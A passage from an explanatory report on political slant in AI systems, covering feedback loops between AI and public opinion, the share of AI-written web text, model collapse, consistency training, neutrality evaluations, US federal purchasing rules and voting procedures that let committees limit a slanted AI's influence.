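Slower retraining makes the tilt worse here. With reliance at 0.3, raising persistence from 0.7 to 0.9 moves the consensus from 0.66 to 0.69, while lowering persistence to 0.1 moves it to 0.63. After the first round all the residents hold the same belief, so it no longer matters whose beliefs the AI learns from. The tilt remains only in the AI's first output, and a slowly retrained AI retains that output for longer.

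### Why fast retraining is fragile

The main theorem concerns a different situation, in which a majority and a minority each talk mostly among themselves. Let the majority be π times as large as the minority, and let people be *h* times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to a member of the other. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a range of *h* that starts above 2π and extends beyond 20π. They prove that there is a threshold for persistence, ρ*, between 0 and 1:

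- If ρ is below ρ*, the set of training weights that reduce the learning gap for every *h* in the range and every combination of the two groups' reliance has measure zero, which means it has no width.
- If ρ is above ρ*, that set has positive measure, so a whole range of training weights works.

In their proof, the threshold is 0.5 or higher. The theorem doesn't establish that slower retraining always reduces the tilt. It doesn't apply to the small case, because the two groups there are equal in size and mix freely.

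Suppose, for example, that the majority is twice as large as the minority and *h* is 10. A fair consensus would draw 67% of its value from the majority's initial estimates. Without an AI, the majority's share is 78%, because its members hear their own views repeated so often. An AI that weights the two groups by size could correct this, depending on who uses it.

| Majority's share of influence | Minority relies on the AI (0.9, majority 0.05) | Majority relies on the AI (0.9, minority 0.05) |
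|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 78% |
| Fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) | 85% | 53% |
| Slow retraining (ρ = 0.95) | 73% | 64% |

When the AI is retrained quickly, the group that relies on it soon replaces its own estimates with the AI's. The AI then learns from people who have mostly copied it, and the group's original knowledge is gradually lost. Lowering the majority's training weight would help in the first column but do more damage in the second, so no single weight works for both. An AI that is retrained slowly keeps more of its first, balanced summary, and that summary is better than having no AI in both cases.

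This test of robustness is very demanding because one set of weights must work whether almost nobody or almost everybody in either group relies on the AI. A fast AI can fail it and still improve learning. If both groups rely on the AI equally, weighting them by size always reduces the gap in this model, however fast the AI retrains. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that for any single, fully known environment, some range of training weights helps. But in practice a developer doesn't know the environment, and it may change.

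### Weighting the majority or the minority

When both groups rely on the AI equally, putting too much training weight on the majority always makes the learning gap larger than it would be without an AI. This happens when the majority's weight is above π²/(π² + 1), where π is the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's. For a majority twice the minority's size, the limit is 80%. Above the limit, the gap also grows as the groups become more segregated.

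Favouring the minority in training can correct the majority's excess influence, but only at moderate levels of segregation. Suppose the AI gives the minority 60% of the training weight, everyone's reliance is 0.1 and persistence is 0.5. The majority's fair share of influence is still 67%.

| How much likelier people are to be connected within their own group | Majority's share without AI | Majority's share with AI |
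|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 68% | 63% |
| 10 times | 78% | 63% |
| 100 times | 80% | 47% |

In the well-mixed population there is little to correct, so the AI overcorrects. In the highly segregated population, the groups rarely hear from each other and the AI becomes the main link between them, so its extra weighting of the minority dominates. A developer who boosted under-represented voices by the same amount everywhere would therefore help some communities and mislead others.

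### One AI or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with local aggregators, which could be specialised models, newspapers or professional bodies. They assume two topics, each known at first hand to only one group. Each local aggregator learns about its topic only from the informed group, and that group relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. Under these assumptions, people learn more about both topics than they would without any aggregator.

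Replacing the local aggregators with a global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. The global AI uses the same training weights for both topics, so any extra weight on refuse workers, which helps on rubbish collection, also applies to hospitals, which they know little about. In the model, the learning gaps on the two topics always add up to 1 with the global AI and to less than 1 with local aggregators, so at least one gap must be larger with the global AI.

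However, a large model could in practice avoid the conflict by learning to give more weight to refuse workers on rubbish and to nurses on hospitals. The result also depends on local sources knowing their subject, and some outlets, such as the Kalamazoo Beacon with its 16 stories about one candidate, only look like local sources.

### What the model leaves out

Everyone in the model gets one piece of evidence at the start and nothing afterwards. A real city that hires a contractor can check its accounts a year later and may correct a bad estimate. But new evidence doesn't always break the loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who make a new measurement every round and can still converge on a false value. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimates. By counting the same evidence repeatedly,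 they become too confident for later measurements to change their minds.

An error gets locked in if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where *N* − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. Otherwise, everyone's estimates converge on the truth. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition but acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI's trust in each of the 100 users were only 0.01, lock-in would require λ₂ above 1, so users would have to trust the AI more than themselves.

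Acemoglu and colleagues also keep each person's reliance fixed and above zero, so nobody can lose trust in the AI and stop using it. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, let people choose how much to rely on the AI. In their model, users with common preferences accept the AI's default output, users with less common ones correct it, and those with the most unusual preferences do the work themselves. Training on the results can make each generation's output more uniform, which they call a "death spiral". People who opt out or give the AI more information slow this down, and variety can recover for a time. But a directional bias, such as a slight lean to the left, still gets into users' work, even though they try to remove it.

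Acemoglu and colleagues' model also has only one global AI. Rival AIs with different training weights might offset one another's tilts, though probably not by much if they share as many errors as current ones seem to. The model also assumes that no one tries to manipulate the AI, initial estimates are honest, and training weights never change. In reality, the operators of the Pravda network publish millions of articles that could increase their training weight without adding any knowledge.

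### How much of the web is AI-written?

The loop can operate through pre-training only if AI-influenced text reaches the collections that developers use. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing, compared with almost none before 2022. Since January 2025 the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

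In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI in only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. The comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues, also for English-language pages, is 33%, although both teams used the same archive and detector, Open Pangram.

The two teams seem to have set the detector differently. On pages from before ChatGPT, where nearly every detection must be a false alarm, it flagged about 1% of .com pages in the Pew study but 4.5% of English-only pages in the other. The Pew setting was therefore probably stricter and missed more AI text. Visokay and colleagues, unlike Bestvater and colleagues, also corrected their estimate for false alarms and missed pages. In their tests, the detector caught roughly 72% of fully AI-written English text, but correcting the Pew figure at that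 rate would raise it only to about 13%, which leaves part of the gap unexplained.

The share is higher among new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues found a similar share among pages published since ChatGPT's release, but Pew Research Center cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random sample. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the share at about half of new articles, with no growth since early 2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite counted only articles and lists, so the AI share could still be growing across the web as a whole.

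AI text is least common on the kind of page where a committee would publish its decision. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 5.8% of .gov pages, compared with 29.5% of .com pages. It is also rarer on the best-connected sites (11.6%) than on the least connected (27.5%), so a developer who favours prominent sites will collect less of it.

An AI-written page may express a person's own opinion, since a resident may ask a chatbot only to polish their argument. Dolezal and colleagues come closest to measuring a change in content. They found that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment, but they found no significant decline in factual accuracy or stylistic variety as AI text spread. They interpret the similarity as a narrowing of viewpoints, which goes too far. The similarity scores were tiny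 for both kinds of page (0.070 and 0.053), and two pages on the same subject can be similar even if they take opposing sides.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline in a model's quality or variety when developers train each new model on text from earlier ones. Suppose 1% of passages about rubbish collection argue for a residents' cooperative. A model that learns this share perfectly and writes 100 passages for its successor has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never mentioning cooperatives. If the successor learns from nothing else, it can't recover the idea. A rare political view could disappear this way without anyone arguing against it.

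*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that collapse is inevitable if models train only on AI output, and that even a small proportion of AI output in the training data can cause it. But *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the term, counts at least eight definitions of collapse. The strictest includes any increase in error, so researchers can disagree about whether a slight decline in performance counts.

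Fresh human text makes a large difference. *Model non-collapse* (2025) studies a simple version of the problem, estimating how often each item in a fixed set occurs, and shows that collapse can be avoided if every new batch has a lasting chance of including real samples. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that adding AI text to the real data, instead of replacing it, can prevent collapse in well-behaved models, but also proves that some models still collapse severely.

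About three-quarters of web pages still contain no detectable AI text, so a total collapse seems unlikely, but a moderate shift is plausible. Suppose 80% of human passages on rubbish collection favour contractors, and post-training has raised that share to 98% in a model's output. If AI supplies 24% of the text, the overall share in favour rises to 0.76 × 80% + 0.24 × 98%, or about 84%. If AI supplies half, it rises to 89%. The human text limits the shift only as long as its writers haven't adopted the model's slant.

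### Have people's words and opinions changed?

People have adopted some of AI's vocabulary, even in speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, studied recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), summarising research of this kind, reports that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Some of the academics may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped write.

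*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) avoids that problem by using unscripted conversations from science and technology podcasts. In 22.1 million words of conversation, it found a moderate but significant increase in words associated with AI. The podcasts were chosen because their speakers were likely to have encountered AI-written text, so the increase among the general public may be smaller.

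According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, these words probably became so common in AI output because of preference training, not the text that models learned from. If so, developers accidentally added a habit that has already spread to people, and later models will learn from what those people say and write. Political slant could spread the same way, but people can pick up a word like "delve" without changing their opinions.

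Evidence on opinions is much weaker. In laboratory experiments, a bias has passed from people to an AI and on to other people, but only in simple tasks such as judging faces. Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by studying WildChat's records of about 167,000 ChatGPT users. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion, and tested whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer version of the model. Variety began to fall faster, or to rise more slowly, after all three switches they could test.

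Other results were mixed. Over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. A new version may be better at certain tasks and attract more requests for them. The measure records which ideas people brought up, not which side they took, so variety would fall if more users asked about the same election, even if they disagreed about who should win.

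## What reduces the risk, and at what cost?

Developers can train a model to treat opposing political sides much more alike, and this remedy has the best test results so far. Changes to the training text are mostly untested, and so are the US government's rules. Whatever model it uses, a committee can also protect itself by having members write down their judgments before they consult an AI.

### Changing and disclosing the text

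A developer could balance the left-leaning and right-leaning text in Dolma3 by showing the model each right-leaning document 1.77 times on average. But that might mostly repeat posts from blogs and online communities, which supplied much of the right-leaning text in an earlier OLMo collection. It is also unclear how much the model's answers would change. Extra partisan text usually shifted small models only slightly, and Ceron and colleagues leave the effect of changing the mix to future research.

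Filtering training data has limits. Removing official sites would leave in most of the Chinese text that matches state media, and no filter can restore what censors deleted.

Ceron and colleagues want developers to document the mix of views in their training data, so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to it. They don't recommend giving every view an equal share, partly because some views conflict with constitutions or human rights. Some laws already require partial documentation of training data. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites the European Union's AI Act and a California law. The EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template asks large companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. California requires a high-level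 description of the datasets.

Neither law requires a count of political content. Researchers could check a list of domains to see which newspapers a company had used, but the list would not show that someone had copied a government script onto a site for reading novels.

### Training for consistency

A single answer often can't reveal slant. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and Islam. For Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm and blamed the religion's teachings and institutions. For Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and blamed governments and extremist movements instead. Either answer is defensible alone, but the two apply different standards.

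Phan and colleagues built a test from 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model must argue for and against each subject. One AI judge scores "sentiment consistency" by comparing the rhetoric of the paired answers. Another scores "helpfulness consistency" by rating how fully each answer does what the user asked. A good model needs to do well on both, because a model can do well on the first by hedging everything and on the second by arguing whatever it is told.

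They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which answers that earn a higher reward become more likely. About 500 prompts rewarded helpfulness alone. For about 500 others, a judge placed the answer between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness

Balance is highest at 3, the midpoint. Because the two parts are multiplied, an evasive answer earns little even if it is perfectly balanced.

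| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The first two columns make the trained model look better than it is, because it was trained for this kind of test with rewards based on the same list of manipulation techniques. Despite its name, the helpfulness score averages the ratings of single answers and doesn't measure consistency, so a model that helped one side fully and refused the other would score about the same as one that half-helped both. The last column is better evidence, because Anthropic's prompts compare the two sides directly and differ from the training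 prompts.

Even that score depends on the test. Grok 4.3 scored 53% on this test, but in the Swedish study it argued either side on request more than 90% of the time.

The method needs little training, only about 1,000 prompts. But if the left-leaning examples are more extreme than the right-leaning ones, the midpoint between them will be off-centre, and the model will learn to treat that midpoint as balanced. The topics are mostly American, and each test is a single exchange. Phan and colleagues measured the model's answers, not whether people who read them were less likely to adopt a slant.

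### Instructions, and how deep neutrality goes

Using a system prompt takes even less effort. Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, which raised sentiment consistency but lowered helpfulness by about as much. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and users trusted them more. The two results are compatible, because readers may see a cautious answer as neutral even if it does less of what they asked.

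Post-training can also make a model's answers neutral while leaving its partisan associations in place. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the versions of Llama 3.1 8B from before and after post-training. The earlier version continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the later one described the proposal neutrally. Tam also measured the sentences along a direction in the model's internal activity that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democrats. After post-training, the sentences spanned less than a quarter of their former range along this direction. The direction remained, however, and in earlier work, shifting the model's activity along it had made its text more partisan.

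Tam concludes that a model may not stay neutral if it infers a user's party and tailors its answers to that party. The model Tam studied is small and dates from 2024, and Tam identified the direction only in the later version, so the comparison with the earlier one is rough. Nobody seems to have checked whether consistency training has a deeper effect.

Even-handed training also can't make up for poor sources, so a developer who trains a balanced model still has to deal with data voids. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how well models handle information about German parties. When the information supplied was good, the models scored 94–99% for every party. When relevant information was absent, one model scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the other parties.

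### Who decides what counts as slanted?

Developers mostly test their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models, and that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. The second figure understates bias in political answers because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a thousand dealt with a contested political subject, 0.01% of all answers would equal 10% of the political ones. The test also left out web search, which ChatGPT was using when it recommended a candidate based on the Kalamazoo Beacon.

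Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Bias scores also depend on which model grades the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, the scores for Meta's Llama 4 changed most. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one sounded helpful without doing what the user had asked.

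In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that companies can't credibly grade their own work and that independent experts should set the standard. They interviewed experts with different outlooks, turned their reasoning into written rules, and adjusted an AI judge until it applied the rules as the experts did. When the experts judged the neutrality of news answers, their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers often want 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions, so even trained experts with shared rules disagree fairly often about what is neutral.

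Goldfarb and colleagues settle the remaining disputes by majority vote, which makes the choice of experts important. They also keep their test questions secret so that companies can't train for them, but this also keeps outsiders from checking the questions for slant. Most of the team works for Forum AI, which builds such evaluations and stands to gain if companies stop grading themselves.

### Is neutrality possible, or desirable?

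Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, because the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position and declining to answer favours whichever side is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, aims and effects, and considered neutral effects unattainable. For example, a chatbot could give savings and jobs equal space, without being designed to favour either, and still turn councillors against a waste contract because most of them had never thought about jobs.

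This is a good argument against promising perfect neutrality but a weak one against trying to reduce slant. Fisher, Appel and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz as saying that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and describe eight ways to approximate it, from refusing to answer to presenting all reasonable views. When they tested models on political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers, whereas DeepSeek-R1 took a side in about 21%. However, GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and its labels matched those of human checkers only 75% of the time.

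The more practical danger is false balance. If most cities that hired contractors saved money, a chatbot that gives equal space to both claims misleads the councillors. Taking the midpoint between two slanted answers can mislead them too. If a left-leaning answer estimates the saving at $0.2 million and a right-leaning one at $2.4 million, the midpoint is $1.3 million, even if the accounts show $1 million. Phan and colleagues say their method adjusts only contested framing and leaves consensus positions unchanged, but the results they emphasise measure symmetry, helpfulness and values, not factual accuracy.

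A developer can avoid most false balance by balancing viewpoints only on questions of value and following the evidence on questions of fact. This requires sorting the questions, and people disagree about which are which. Fisher, Appel and colleagues give the example of whether human activity causes climate change, which fixed sorting rules may handle badly.

They also suggest letting many openly biased models compete, with users choosing among them or comparing them. Partisan versions of GPT-4o improved people's judgment in trials, but the participants were assigned their assistants. People tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views when they can choose, so a market of partisan models could leave each councillor with one that flatters them.

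Real variety may also be hard to supply, since even Gab's Arya mostly gave left-leaning arguments. Fisher, Appel and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" to show each model's leanings. A label would help people choose a model, but it might not protect them from that model's bias, because people in the budget experiment who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't.

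### The American rules for government purchases

The executive order of July 2025 requires the AI models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". To justify this, the White House cites cases such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. It argues that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Supporters can fairly say that any customer may set terms, and that without them agencies get models that reflect the developer's values.

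The order is less strict than it sounds. It bans developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments, so it doesn't clearly cover slant that a model absorbs from its training text. Companies can also meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing their ideological choices, for instance by publishing the system prompt.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, tells agencies what to request:

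- At a minimum, vendors must supply a policy on acceptable use, a summary document about the model, its training or its data, resources for users, and a way to report biased answers.
- Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

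By October 2026, some agencies were applying the order more strictly than others. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had faced objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. The GSA's new contract clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to follow. A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates based on the original principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

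Some critics consider the rules too weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves, don't have to name their data sources, and receive the complaints about their own products. Agencies have to revise existing contracts only where practicable. They also kept using Grok after civil society groups had sent OMB examples of its false and inflammatory answers.

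Others fear that the rules themselves could let those in power control what models say. The order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and counts concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of it. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to make its model avoid those subjects, and if it sells the same model to the public, the change affects everyone who uses it. OMB's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the reference to diversity, so its wording is fairer. But GSA's clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend their use at any time. An administration of either party could use those powers against answers it dislikes.

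Both criticisms can be right, since vague rules are easy to evade and to enforce selectively. No published study seems to have tested whether the order has made any model more or less slanted.

### How a committee can protect itself

Some procedures can limit the damage from a slanted AI even when the group using it doesn't know which way it leans. No experiment appears to have compared these procedures in groups with a slanted AI, so the evidence comes from studies of individuals and from calculation.

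Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's lowers performance only slightly. In the trial with 70 clinicians, those who gave their own diagnosis first scored only three points lower than those who saw the AI's first. But recording a first answer doesn't protect people for long, since first answers in the faces experiment still drifted toward the biased network's. Recording first answers also does little good if group members then revise them and only the revised answers count.

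The nine-voter example shows how much the procedure can matter. As before, voters are right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and voters who consult the AI follow it half the time.

| Procedure | Majority right |
|---|---|
| Nobody consults the AI | 82.8% |
| All nine consult it before voting | 77.5% |
| Five consult it | 82.0% |
| Two consult it | 84.1% |
| Each of the nine consults a different AI | 83.0% |
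| All vote first, and the AI decides only 5–4 votes | 86.2% |

The last procedure works best because it uses the AI's advice once instead of letting it influence every member's vote. If the AI is right, the group needs four correct members, which happens 94.6% of the time. If the AI is wrong, the group needs six, which happens 60.9% of the time. The group's overall accuracy is 0.75 × 94.6% + 0.25 × 60.9%, or 86.2%. Banning the AI would lower this group's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. The rule helps as long as the AI is more accurate than a single member, and a slanted AI can never overturn a clear majority.

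Using different AIs recovers the accuracy lost by sharing one but adds almost nothing more, because their errors are still correlated. The 83.0% figure assumes the correlation of 0.40 that Begin and colleagues give for models from different families. Different models may also lean the same way politically, so using different AIs protects less against slant than against random mistakes.

Keeping some members away from AI preserves independent judgment, but those members lose good advice. The clinicians without AI scored 7 to 10 points lower than the others. A committee could rotate which members work without AI so that the same people don't always go without its advice.

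Weighting members by their track record has more direct experimental support, since it made the mixed crowds in the headline study clearly more accurate. Few committees keep the records this requires. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose that institutions keep decision records for accountability, and a committee could use the same records to set its weights.

### Comparing the remedies

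| Remedy | Where it acts | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalance or filter text | Text to model | Expensive retraining, possibly on weaker sources | Small shifts in small models |
| Disclose training data | Text to model | Companies give up some secrecy | No test of its effect on slant |
| Consistency training | Model | About 1,000 prompts, with a risk of false balance | Large gains in one small model, no test on users |
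| Neutrality instructions | Model | Less helpful answers | Mixed results |
| Openly partisan models | Model to person | Less trust, and people may pick models that agree with them | Trials with 2,500 individuals |
| Federal purchasing rules | Developer | Paperwork and political discretion | No test of their effect |
| Vote first, then consult | Person to group | Slightly less benefit from good advice | One small trial of individuals, and calculation |
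| Weight by track record | Person to group | Years of records with known outcomes | Good results on headlines |

Changing the training text or the model can affect millions of users at once, but someone has to decide for all of them what balance means. A voting procedure protects only the committee that adopts it, and only on questions with a right answer, but its members can start using it at their next meeting without agreeing on what a neutral chatbot would say.
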